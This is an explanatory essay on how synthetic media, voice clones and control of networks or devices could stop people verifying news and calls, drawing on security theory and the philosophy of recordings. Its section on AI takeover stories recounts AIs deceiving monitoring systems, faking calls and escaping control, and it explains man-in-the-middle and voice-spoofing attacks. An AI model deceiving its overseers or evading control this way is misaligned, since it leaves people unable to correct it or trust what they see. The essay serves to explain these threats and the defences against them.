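# How mass synthetic media and fake broadcasts could leave people unable to verify what is real

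## What it would mean for an AI to fabricate the news and the calls

People learn most of what they know about the world outside their local area from broadcasts, websites and phone calls, and AI can now imitate everything those channels carry. In the extreme case, an AI system, or a group of people using one, would fill those channels with invented bulletins, speeches and calls until ordinary people could no longer tell which were real. This has not happened at full scale, although fake bulletins have aired on real television stations.

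A couple might be watching the evening news when a newsreader they have watched for years reports a gas leak at a chemical plant west of the city and tells residents to drive north. A few minutes later the prime minister repeats the instruction from the usual lectern. Then the phone rings, and a voice that sounds like their daughter's tells them, in tears, that the police are turning cars back on the north road and they must stay indoors. Each of the three messages could be real or fake, so there are eight possible situations, and the right response depends on which one the couple are in. If all three messages are real, the evacuation has gone wrong and the couple should probably stay indoors. If only the call is fake, someone is trying to keep them at home while the gas arrives. If only the call is real, there may be no gas leak.

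*Synthetic media* is audio, images or video that an AI system has generated or altered. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, as the prime minister's address does if it is fake. A *voice clone* is a synthetic voice that software builds from a sample of a particular person's speech, and the daughter's voice is one if it is fake. A computer-generated newsreader who resembles no real person is synthetic media but not a deepfake. Old footage with a false caption is neither, though it may fool as many people.

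### What generators can do in late 2026

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes three ways of making a voice. Text-to-speech turns typed words into speech. Voice conversion extracts the words and pitch from one person's speech and combines them with a numerical description of another person's voice, producing the same sentence in that second voice. Voice cloning needs only typed text and the numerical description, which recent systems can compute from a few seconds of audio, so a voicemail greeting is long enough. On a phone call, conversion lets a human actor supply the sobs and hesitations, while with cloning a language model can write the lines and no human needs to be on the call.

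AI can now hold a live spoken conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, answered spoken questions in about a third of a second on average, close to the pace of human conversation. Google's Veo 3, from May 2025, generates video with matching speech and background noise.

Synthetic voices still have weaknesses. Sun and colleagues report that voice conversion carries over a speaker's timbre and average intonation but does not reliably capture an accent. Text-to-speech systems may slip into a different accent on rare words. Because developers train these models to minimise average error, the output also drifts towards a typical speaker and loses some of what makes a person's speech distinctive. A parent who knows how their daughter pronounces her street's name might therefore notice a mistake in a faked call, if the line is clear and the parent is calm.

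The useful clues often lie outside the sound of a call. In *Attack Technique* (2026), a blogger describes a supposed American Express call in a robotic voice similar to the company's own automated one. The blogger could tell it was fake because the caller had neither the blogger's name nor the card number, the blogger had been using a different card for weeks, and the company already had an app for sending notifications. These clues all depended on the caller controlling only that one phone call.

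### Four levels of control

How much an adversary controls decides which checks still work, and it is useful to separate four levels.

At the level of *flooding*, the adversary can publish any number of fakes, but real sources still reach people. The couple can change the channel, open the broadcaster's website or ring their daughter back, and what they get will be genuine. The volume of fakes can still mislead them by exploiting the shortcuts people use to decide what to believe. Elizabeth Seger, in *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), points out that people short of time ask whether many others seem to believe a thing, and whether the people close to them do. Automated accounts can make a belief look widespread, and cloned voices could, in principle, make it seem to come from a friend or relative.

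With a *seized channel*, the adversary controls one trusted outlet, such as a television station, an alert system or an official account, so the fabrication also carries that outlet's reputation. Careful viewers can confirm that a bulletin is on the station's own frequency, but this doesn't show that its content is true. People can still discover the fabrication by checking a second outlet, which will contradict the first.

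*Network control* means that the adversary can read, block, delay, alter or invent anything sent over telephone and internet lines, including the calls people make to check a story. When the couple ring their daughter back, the adversary answers in her voice. At the same moment, the real daughter may be hearing a clone of her mother say that everything is fine. Security engineers call such an adversary a *man in the middle*, because it sits between two people and poses to each as the other. It can also simply block the call, which can frighten a family as much as a forged one. But controlling the network does not let the adversary produce a valid *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can make for a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Signatures are one form of *authentication*, which proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it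 on the way, regardless of whether the message looks real.

*Device control* removes that protection for most people, because the adversary also controls the phones and computers they use to see, hear and check things. A compromised phone can display "verified" beside a forged message. People can then check a message only through a *separate channel*, one that does not pass through the system that carried it. The couple, for example, might drive across town to see their daughter in person.

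The four levels describe how deep the control goes, but not how many people it reaches. A criminal who has taken over one family's router has something close to network control over that family but no power over the neighbours, so the family can check a report by asking next door. If an adversary controls a whole country's lines, asking the neighbours helps less because they have seen the same bulletin, though they can still report what they saw from their own windows.

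### Three harms

The obvious harm is that people will believe a fake, even a poor one. Seger recalls the panic at Oxford Circus in London in 2017. Two men shouted at each other on an underground platform, false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded. Nobody had planned it, but the city was on a high terrorism alert and people were ready to run.

Disbelieving something real can do as much harm as believing something fake. If the chemical leak is genuine and the couple dismiss the bulletin as a deepfake, they breathe the gas. Some people benefit from this sort of doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, and their gain is called the *liar's dividend*. Seger mentions claims of faked video that were used to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

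People may also give up on finding out what is real. Seger opens with an example in which an emergency text warns of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest large city. The news has reported tension between nuclear powers for months, clips of leaders threatening retaliation are circulating, and people online seem terrified, though many of the accounts are bots. The recipient's first thought is that the text could well be fake, and there is no real way of knowing. This person has stopped expecting evidence to help, even though no single forgery has persuaded them of anything. An adversary can probably cause this just by flooding people with content, without taking over any broadcast stations.

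Reducing one of these harms can increase another. A household that ignores every alert will never fall for a false one, but it will also fail to act when an alert is real. Advice that only makes people more suspicious moves them from the first harm to the second and, if they take it far enough, to the third. A defence is worth having if it helps people tell real from fake, which is harder than making them suspicious.

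### Where the scenario comes from

Seger was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI and was thinking about the pandemic. She worried that a society whose members cannot agree on what is happening cannot act together in an emergency. Her nuclear text involves flooding and perhaps a seized alert system. The phone lines still work, so the recipient could presumably call someone.

In *A Paranoid Future Scenario For AI* (2024), an essay from Kennesaw State University, Bill Franks describes how an AI system could alter conversations as they happen. He starts with virtual meeting spaces where people appear as lifelike avatars. The company that runs the space already handles every word, and may translate speech using an imitation of the speaker's voice. It could easily begin cutting speech that breaks its rules, much as producers use a delay to cut live television. It could then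 replace what people say. One person praises Candidate A, but their friend hears praise for Candidate B. When the friend responds with a surprised question, the system replaces it with "I agree", and each leaves with a false belief about what the other said.

Franks adds that the same could happen in texting apps and mobile calls, which would amount to full network control. He calls this technically plausible but does not predict it, and he concludes that anything important would require meeting in person or some other means of validation. The essay does not address a practical difficulty for the censor. Two friends who meet will compare notes, so the censor would have to keep every altered conversation consistent with every later one, or keep the friends apart.

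A third source of this idea is stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control. Faked news is less common in these stories than one might expect.

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) centres on deception of this kind, but the forgeries are meant mainly to convince monitoring systems that all is well, rather than to imitate a prime minister or a daughter on the phone. Early in the story, during a war game, automated drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the communications coming out of it, so that everything looks fine to the people keeping score. Engineers add satellites and more cameras, so that if one link fails a hundred others will show the truth. Over the years, however, machines come to build the cameras, the links and the auditing systems as well, and their overriding aim is that nobody ever reports a problem. In the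 end the machines seize the data centres and fill the records with "images of optimal news forever".

The story is still relevant to the household, because a hundred news sites, like a hundred cameras, protect nobody if one party can corrupt them all. Christiano also describes the third harm, in which the public still has watchdogs but goes numb because they can always produce a frightening story and nobody can tell the sound warnings from the bogus ones. He presents the story as a deliberately unlucky case, in which the technical problem is harder and the outcome worse than he expected, so it illustrates how such a failure might work but not how likely it is.

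In Gwern's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an escaped AI called Clippy fakes communications, though this is a minor part of the story. To get computing power, it appears behind synthetic faces on video calls with sales representatives. It forges inflammatory comments in the style of security researchers, whose employers fire them. The researchers truthfully deny writing the comments, but nobody believes them. Clippy uses AI doubles of presidents to confuse their associates and to rehearse attacks on them. It also infects about a billion devices, including ordinary smartphones, which makes the story a fair picture of device control.

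*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) includes no fabricated broadcasts or calls in the ending where the AI race continues. Officials do wonder whether an AI could run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies can, and Chinese and Russian bots are active in the background. But Agent-5, the AI that takes power, does so through ordinary lobbying and excellent advice. It prefers to be trusted because, although an open coup might succeed, people could still shut it down. The public remembers old warnings of "massive disinformation" that never came true, and so discounts newer warnings. A sequel from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), includes flooding, with tens of thousands of disguised bots spreading stories against the United States, but its escaped AI still approaches foreign leaders under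 its own name.

These omissions deserve some weight, because a fake national bulletin is conspicuous and an AI that already has influence over the government has little reason to risk one. Forecasts of a flood of synthetic media also have a mixed record. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) lists a rise in AI-generated propaganda among the things that Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 but that had not happened. This is evidence against assuming that people will flood the channels as soon as they can. It is much weaker evidence about an adversary with a specific reason to do so, such as a government at war or an AI that has lost its access and is running out of time.

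### An AI acting for itself, or people using one

Franks's censor is a company or a state that uses AI as a tool, while Clippy is an AI acting for itself. The AI Futures Project's story combines the two, since governments invite the escaped AI onto their computers for their own ends. The difference hardly matters to the couple on the evening of the leak, because whether ringing back works depends on what the adversary controls, not on who the adversary is.

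Whether an AI or a government fabricates the news and calls affects how such a situation could come about and how long it could last. A government may already have legal power over the telephone companies, whereas an AI would have to break in or wait for someone to give it access. A government also needs staff, who tend to talk. An AI needs far fewer people and can give each victim individual attention. Gwern calculates that a single copy of Clippy, sending one reply a second and waiting an hour between replies to any one person, can keep more than 3,600 people busy at once.

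The content of the fakes might differ too. Fraudsters, and governments trying to cause panic, need people to act, so their fakes tend to be alarming, which at least gives people a reason to check them. An AI in the position Christiano imagines would benefit if people did nothing. Its seven o'clock news would report a quiet day, the daughter would ring to say she was fine, and the couple would have no reason to act or to check whether either was real.

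## What security theory says a network controller can and cannot forge

An adversary who controls the couple's telephone and internet lines can answer in their daughter's voice when they ring her back, but cannot forge her digital signature. Security engineers explained this difference decades before anyone could clone a voice. It holds only under conditions that an ordinary household can easily fail to meet.

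### The adversary as the network

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) studied an active saboteur rather than an eavesdropper who only listens. The saboteur can obtain any message that passes through the network, then alter it or resend it under another name. He is also an ordinary user, so he can start a conversation with anyone and receive messages from anyone. A textbook chapter, *The Dolev-Yao model*, credits the 1983 paper with the basic intruder used in virtually all later work, who can delete, replay, fake and redirect messages and is limited only by the cryptography. In effect, the adversary is the network, and every message passes through him.

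In public-key encryption, each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a secret key, which unlocks it. With a digital signature, the owner signs a message using a secret key, and anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. Dolev and Yao assume that nobody can break the encryption, that only the owner knows a secret key, and that everyone can look up everyone else's public key in a directory that nobody can tamper with.

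A careless procedure can fail even when all of these assumptions hold. In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, a sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key and attaches the sender's name unencrypted. The recipient confirms receipt by sending the message back, encrypted with the public key of whoever is named. A saboteur can intercept the original, replace the sender's name with his own and forward it. The recipient, following the procedure, then returns the message encrypted with the saboteur's key, so he can read it without breaking any cipher. Encrypting the sender's name along with the message solves the problem. Dolev and Yao then show that adding another layer of encryption to the repaired procedure makes it breakable again, because the saboteur can start new conversations that get one of the users to remove the layers of encryption for him.

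The paper gives exact tests for whether a saboteur can defeat certain simple kinds of protocol. Passing such a test proves a protocol secure only against the moves the model allows, and attackers sometimes find others. Researchers have broken at least one protocol that had a similar proof of security.

The couple's weakest assumption is the directory. If their daughter's public key reaches them over lines the adversary controls, the adversary can substitute its own. Browsers and messaging apps deal with this by trying, in various ways, to build a trustworthy directory on top of an untrustworthy network.

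### How a man in the middle substitutes a key

Suppose the mother's phone and the daughter's phone need a shared secret key to encrypt a call. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to agree on one over a public line, which can be shown with small numbers. Both phones use the public numbers 5 and 23. Each phone picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder. If the mother's secret number is 6, her phone sends 8. If the daughter's is 15, her phone sends 19. The mother's phone then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the daughter's raises 8 to the power of 15. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key.

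An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but needs one of the secret numbers to get any further. Anyone could find one by trial and error when the numbers are this small. Real systems use numbers so large that no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the secret in a useful time.

A man in the middle does not have to find it. It can pick a secret number of its own, say 13, which gives a remainder of 21, and then proceed as follows:

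1. The mother's phone sends 8. The adversary keeps the 8 and sends 21 to the daughter.
2. The daughter's phone sends 19. The adversary keeps the 19 and sends 21 to the mother.
3. The mother's phone combines 21 with her secret number and gets a key of 18. The adversary gets the same key by combining 8 with its own secret number.
4. The daughter's phone gets a key of 7, and so does the adversary, using 19.
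5. The adversary unlocks whatever the mother sends with 18, reads it or rewrites it, locks the result with 7 and passes it on.

Both phones now correctly show that the call is encrypted. But each shares a key with the adversary, because nothing in the key exchange showed either phone who had sent the number it received.

Now suppose that the mother and daughter had copied down each other's public numbers at lunch last month. The mother wrote down 19, but her phone has just received 21, so she knows that someone is interfering. The adversary could avoid detection by passing on the real 19, but it does not know 15, the private number used to produce it. Without that number it cannot compute the key, so it can only relay the call without reading it or cut it off. The mother's note does not have to be secret, but it does have to be correct, which is why they had to exchange the numbers in person.

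The note identifies a phone rather than a person. The numbers would still match if someone had stolen the daughter's unlocked phone, if someone were telling her what to say, or if she were mistaken about the north road.

### How a browser recognises a news site

People can't exchange keys in person with every news site, so browsers rely on third parties to vouch for each site's key. A *certificate* is a signed statement from an organisation called a certificate authority, or issuer, that a particular public key belongs to a particular web address. The companies that make browsers and operating systems install a list of trusted issuers' public keys in advance. This list serves the same purpose as a key exchanged in person, provided it reached the household before the adversary took control of the network.

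When the couple open the broadcaster's website, the site sends its certificate, and the browser checks the issuer's signature, the address and the dates. A copied certificate would pass these checks, so the site must also use its secret key to sign data unique to this connection. Under TLS 1.3, the current standard for secure web connections, sites make these signatures with RSA or an elliptic-curve method, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). If everything works, an adversary between the couple and the site can let the real page through, trigger a warning or block the page, but cannot show them a forged one.

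The check covers only the address. It does not protect someone who follows a link to a similar-looking address, for which the adversary can get a valid certificate. It also does not show that the news is true or that nobody has broken into the newsroom.

Issuing a certificate also relies on the network. Before signing, an issuer must check that the applicant controls the web address. It usually gives the applicant a random value, then looks for that value on the site or in the site's entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book. An adversary between the issuer and the site can supply the expected answer and receive a genuine certificate for somebody else's address. In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018), Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton University showed that this works in practice by diverting internet traffic meant for their own test sites and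 obtaining certificates from leading issuers.

Such interception has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2023 the administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service with servers in Germany, discovered that someone had been intercepting its users' connections for months using certificates from a legitimate issuer. The administrator noticed because the attacker had let one of the certificates expire.

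Industry rules now require issuers to repeat the check from several distant places on the internet and, since September 2025, to refuse a certificate if too many of those places get a different answer. This stops an adversary who controls only the lines near the issuer, or who has diverted traffic in one region, because the other checkpoints still reach the real site. It would not have helped jabber.ru, where the interceptor apparently sat directly in front of the servers, so checks from every location would have reached it. A government that controls its own country's lines could therefore probably obtain certificates for news sites hosted there, but would find it much harder to get one for a foreign broadcaster. Site owners can reduce this risk by publishing a signed entry in the address book that names the issuer and the customer account allowed to obtain their certificates.

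Public logs are a further protection. The main browsers reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed promises that independent operators will record it in these logs. Anyone can search the logs, which are structured so that deleting an entry would leave evidence. Engineers developed them after an intruder broke into a Dutch issuer, DigiNotar, in 2011 and created a false certificate for Google. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the certificate, nearly all of them in Iran. An Iranian user exposed the fraud after seeing a warning in Chrome, which Google had programmed to accept only particular keys for its own sites.

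Public logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, and people can find one there only if they check. The certificates used against jabber.ru were in the public logs the whole time. A broadcaster that monitors the logs might discover a false certificate within hours, but the evacuation could be over by then. The logs are a stronger deterrent against an adversary who wants to deceive people for months.

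A government can also ask people to give up the protection themselves. In 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government certificate that would have let the state pose as any website. Google, Mozilla and Apple then blocked the certificate in their browsers. The episode suggests that the government needed some control over people's devices as well as the network.

The couple's television and ordinary phone calls have nothing comparable. Most television sets do not check a signature on the evening bulletin, and ordinary phone calls carry no proof of who is speaking. Broadcasters could sign their recordings, but signing has its own difficulties.

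### Messages between relatives

Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use *end-to-end encryption*, in which the sender's phone locks each message and only the recipient's phone can unlock it. The company that carries the messages cannot read them, but it usually runs the directory from which the phones get each other's keys. Alatawi and Saxena (2023) point out in *VOICE-ZEUS* that a dishonest or hacked server can hand out its own key instead, which is the key substitution described above. They write that without a further check, this encryption protects against people who only listen, but not against those who interfere.

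This attack takes more than control of the telephone lines, because the app checks the identity of the company's servers much as a browser does. The adversary also needs to break into the company or get its cooperation. That is a serious obstacle for a criminal, but a government may be able to order the company to cooperate.

Users can detect a substituted key by comparing *safety numbers*. Signal computes a 60-digit safety number from both people's public keys, with 30 digits from each, and WhatsApp has an equivalent called a security code. Each half has 10^30 possible values, or roughly 2^100, so an adversary cannot realistically produce a different key with the same digits. Two people who meet can read the numbers to each other, or one can scan a code on the other's screen.

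Many people never do this, and those who do can make mistakes. Alatawi and Saxena mention time pressure, tiredness and distraction as causes. The apps therefore rely on *trust on first contact*. They accept the first key they receive for each person and can show a notice if it later changes. If the mother and daughter have been exchanging messages for three years and the adversary took over the company this week, their old keys still protect them, even though they have never compared anything. The adversary has to introduce a new key, and the notice will reveal the change if anyone pays attention. But the same notice appears whenever someone buys a new phone, so people get used to ignoring it.

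*Key transparency* moves some of this checking from people to software. The company arranges its directory as a tree and computes one short fingerprint from it, which changes if any entry changes. The mother's phone can confirm that the key it received for her daughter is in the directory with that fingerprint. In a directory of a billion people, this takes about 30 short values, because each step up the tree halves the number of branches that remain. The daughter's phone checks that the directory lists her real key. If both phones use the same fingerprint, the company cannot give the mother a false key that the daughter's phone could not detect. WhatsApp and Apple both introduced such systems in 2023.

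An adversary who controlled both the company and the lines could try to show the mother one directory and the daughter another. It would then have to prevent anyone from comparing the two directories' fingerprints. An outside auditor, a satellite connection or a relative who crosses the border with a phone could reveal that the company had signed two different directories for the same day. An adversary might manage to hide this for one evening, but it would be difficult to hide for years.

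### Reading a code aloud

Some calling systems don't use a directory. The two phones exchange keys over the line, each computes a short code from the keys it sent and received, and the callers read the codes to each other. If a man in the middle has substituted his own keys, the two phones will have different sets of keys and almost certainly display different codes.

A 16-bit code has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values and can be read aloud as two words, each from a list of 256. Without further protection, an impostor could keep generating keys until the codes on both sides matched, which would take about 65,000 attempts and hardly any time on a computer. Designers prevent this by making one phone send a fingerprint of its key before it receives the other phone's key. If the phone then changed its key, the new key would not match the fingerprint. An impostor therefore has to choose its keys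 before it can know what codes they will produce, so it gets one guess per call, with one chance in 65,536 of success.

These odds are even worse for an adversary who wants to deceive a whole country. If it intercepted a million calls at once, it could expect the codes to match by luck on about 15 of them. Anyone who compared the codes on the other calls would see that they differed. Adding four bits to each code would reduce the lucky matches to about one.

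The calculation assumes, however, that the mother hears her daughter read the code. The adversary knows which code is on the mother's screen because it took part in the key exchange with her phone, and it also carries the call's audio. If it can imitate the daughter's voice for two words, it can replace the code she reads with the one her mother expects, and the odds of one in 65,536 no longer matter.

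In *Wiretapping via Mimicry* (2014), Maliheh Shirvanian and Nitesh Saxena tested this weakness in calling programs known as crypto phones. They produced false codes in a victim's voice, either by rearranging code words the victim had spoken on earlier calls or by converting other speech into the victim's voice, which took less than three minutes of recordings. In tests on 30 people and automatic detection, the fakes were effective whether the codes were numbers, words or whole sentences. Current speech software needs only a few seconds of speech.

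Alatawi and Saxena found the same weakness in Zoom's encrypted meetings in 2023. Zoom computes a string of digits from the host's public key, the host reads it aloud, and the participants compare it with the digits on their own screens. Since every code uses the same ten digits, an attacker who has recorded the host reading one code may already have all the sounds needed for another. The attacker could be a participant in an earlier meeting or someone in control of Zoom's servers. Once the participants accept the false code, they will also trust the text messages and shared screens that follow, so the attacker does not need to imitate the host any further.

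The researchers used synthetic voices and a public collection of spoken digits instead of a real host's voice, and used a computer to measure how closely the rearranged speech resembled the original. This is good evidence that the audio is easy to make, but weaker evidence about how many people in a real meeting would accept it, especially if they knew the host well.

Alatawi and Saxena trace the problem to the lack of a separate channel, since participants have to check the meeting by listening to it. The remedy is to compare the code outside the call, ideally in person. Some calling programs also store keys from one call to the next, so one careful comparison protects later calls. Using words instead of digits makes rearranged recordings less useful but helps little against a voice clone, which can say anything. The code is as sound as it was in 2014, but people can no longer safely read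 it to each other over the same line.

### Blocking, delaying and choosing

No signature can force a network to deliver a message. Dolev and Yao acknowledge that other kinds of sabotage can defeat any protocol, and the most important of these for a household is blocking messages. If the broadcaster's website will not load and the daughter's messages do not arrive, the couple cannot tell an attack from the network overload that is normal in an emergency.

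Blocking can also lead people towards fakes. An adversary who cannot forge the website or the messaging app can switch them off and leave the television and the ordinary telephone working. The couple will then turn to the television and telephone, which the adversary can imitate. In a similar trick, called a downgrade attack, an attacker forces two computers to fall back on older, weaker encryption.

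An adversary can mislead people using only genuine messages. Suppose the government signs an order at six telling residents to drive north to escape a gas cloud, then signs a correction at seven because the wind has changed. If the adversary delivers the order and blocks the correction, every signature residents check will be valid, and they will still drive into the gas. The adversary could also save a signed order from last year's drill and send it out tonight.

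A signed message can include the time, a serial number and an expiry date, so that people can recognise old messages and notice missing ones. The sender can also publish a signed update every ten minutes, even when there is nothing new to report, which makes a long silence suspicious. But people would learn only that something is missing, not what it was.

An adversary who controls the phones themselves can defeat all of these protections. With control of the daughter's phone, it can send messages using her secret key, so Dolev and Yao's assumption that only the owner knows the key no longer helps. With control of the mother's phone, it can display any safety number. If it controls both phones, even comparing the numbers in person will not expose the attack, because both screens can show the same false number. A safety number written on paper before the takeover does not help either, because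 the phones can display that number.

### Whether AI could break the cryptography

Every limit on what a network controller can do depends on mathematical problems that are believed to be too hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used signature methods, depends on factoring. The public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can compute the secret key.

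In November 2026, Google DeepMind and outside cryptographers described work on RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old size. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two AI agents repeated a known attack that forges a signature without finding the secret key. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own errors in less than four days. They cut the computing time for one forgery from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391 years, mostly through better engineering rather than a new idea. With up to 300,000 cores available, the calculation took just over three days.

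Besides computing power, the attack needs the signing system to first answer about four billion requests containing data that the attacker has chosen. The experiment used a software imitation of such a system. The attack does not work on a device that computes the digest of each message itself before signing, and a stranger who connects to a news site would not normally be able to submit the requests it needs. Antipov also describes a separate proposal for factoring many 1024-bit keys in bulk, which would make each additional key about 30 times cheaper to factor, but nobody has yet done this.

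Neither result threatens the keys that protect modern websites. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. Public issuers abandoned 1024-bit keys for websites more than a decade ago. Factoring a 2048-bit number takes roughly a billion times as much work as factoring a 1024-bit one, by the usual formula for the best established method. Signal and WhatsApp identify their users with elliptic-curve keys, whose security does not depend on factoring.

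In September 2026, however, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in about ten days on thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. It was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), which explains why 2048-bit keys are still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, Google published a proof by one of its AI systems that, if correct, improves on a 1992 guarantee of how quickly an algorithm can factor large numbers. The company had not yet released the files for checking the proof by computer. The result does not break RSA in practice, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Existing methods already appear to run at about that rate, but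 mathematicians had lacked a proof.

At the start of December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but would not name the algorithms involved (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and that it would remain a matter of national security.

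That is more reassuring about bank accounts than about fabricated news, because an adversary who controls a country's lines is likely to be a government or an exceptionally capable AI. The seriousness of the threat depends on what was discovered, and Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offers three possibilities in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone may have found a new way to attack one of the mathematical problems behind current cryptography, a more efficient quantum attack on those problems, or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. An efficient attack that runs on ordinary computers would be fairly serious, he writes, but nothing public shows which explanation, if any, is right.

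The official advice is to move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which runs on ordinary devices but should also withstand quantum computers. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic that already has post-quantum encryption at about 70%. That encryption keeps traffic secret but doesn't prove who sent it. If an adversary could forge a site's signature, it could pose as the site and set up a working post-quantum connection with the couple's browser. Signatures are also due to be replaced later. Matishak and Martin report that an American executive order gives agencies until 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems, and until 2031 to replace signatures.

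The replacements have also come under attack. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, though the work affected no system in use. In late November the company published a theoretical quantum attack that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. The National Cyber Security Centre does not consider this a threat to post-quantum cryptography and advises organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). A signature standard that uses no lattices also exists, but its signatures are much larger.

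On current public evidence, the assumption of unbreakable cryptography still holds for up-to-date websites and apps, but with less certainty than a year ago. An adversary that wants to forge messages must also break a signature method while people are still using it. It can record encrypted conversations now and read them in ten years, but it cannot insert a false message into a call that has already ended.

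### Whether AI could take over the devices

An adversary who can steal a secret key does not need to break the cryptography. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* that advanced AI would transform attack and defence within months.

The Straits Times reports that AI has already exposed weaknesses in widely used software, including serious flaws in the programming language PHP. Many websites run on PHP, so such flaws threaten a news site's servers more directly than its readers' phones.

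Phones keep apps separate, often store important keys in separate hardware, and usually install security updates automatically. Neither the agencies' warning nor the flaws in PHP show that an AI could remotely take over one up-to-date phone, let alone every phone in a city on the same evening.

The warning is more relevant to the organisations that the couple's phones rely on. Certificate issuers, messaging companies and broadcasters all run company networks, and the break-in at DigiNotar let someone impersonate Google to people in Iran without touching their computers. The most valuable thing to steal would be the key a phone maker uses to sign its software updates. Phones reject an update without a valid signature, even if the adversary controls every line. An adversary who also had the key could send malicious updates over the network and take control of the phones. Manufacturers guard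 these keys much more closely than an ordinary office network, often storing them in dedicated hardware.

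## What recordings prove once anyone can make them

Neither the evening bulletin nor the daughter's call has a signature the couple can check, so they have to judge the newsreader's face and the daughter's voice some other way. For about a century, a recording was a good reason to believe that something had happened. Philosophers disagree about why, and the answer affects how good a reason it still is now that software can produce any scene on request.

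### Recordings as a check on what people say

People know about most public events only through *testimony*, meaning someone else's word. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) explains why it is usually reasonable to accept testimony. Anyone who passes on false information risks a reputation as a liar or an idiot, so even people with little goodwill have a motive to be honest and careful. Rini, a philosopher, argues that recordings strengthen this motive and calls them an *epistemic backstop* ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge").

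Sometimes a recording corrects testimony directly. Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then Nixon handed over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. But Rini thinks the possibility of being recorded matters more, because it makes people choose their words more carefully. In 2017 President Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes appeared, and Rini thinks the hint backfired by reminding the public that Comey, who surely knew about Nixon's recordings, had a strong reason to tell the truth.

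Rini worries more that people will stop trusting real recordings than that they will believe deepfakes. She imagines a politician who says something offensive in a video interview and whose staff then insist that the speaker was an actor using live face-swapping software. Experts argue for weeks over a partial blink. Whichever side wins, viewers have learned that they can no longer settle a dispute by looking at a recording. After several such episodes, people may stop worrying that a recording will expose them.

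In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote about the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fake. They expected people to exploit it as the public learned how convincing fakes can be. Public warnings about deepfakes can therefore help liars, although only experiments and real cases can show how often these denials work.

Rini argues that deepfakes reduce video to the status of a painting, making it just another form of testimony. Her example is Leo von Klenze's painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited. When she saw the painting in a Berlin gallery, something about it looked wrong, and a photograph later showed her that Klenze's view was impossible from any real position. She believed the photograph over the painting because a painting is only as reliable as the painter, whereas looking at a photograph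 is closer to seeing the place.

Photoshop made photographs easy to fake decades ago, and no such collapse followed. Rini argues that this was because people could still check a doubtful photograph against video. When a photograph in late 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist checked it against video of the event. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini says in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she is not sure people have another fallback after video.

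### Whether recordings ever stood on their own

The philosopher Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that watching a recording was never like seeing for oneself. He treats cameras as instruments, like thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, usually without knowing who they are. News viewers likewise rely on camera crews, editors and broadcasters to follow certain rules and to punish colleagues who break them. On this view, people have always broken these rules, and deceptive deepfakes are another way of doing so.

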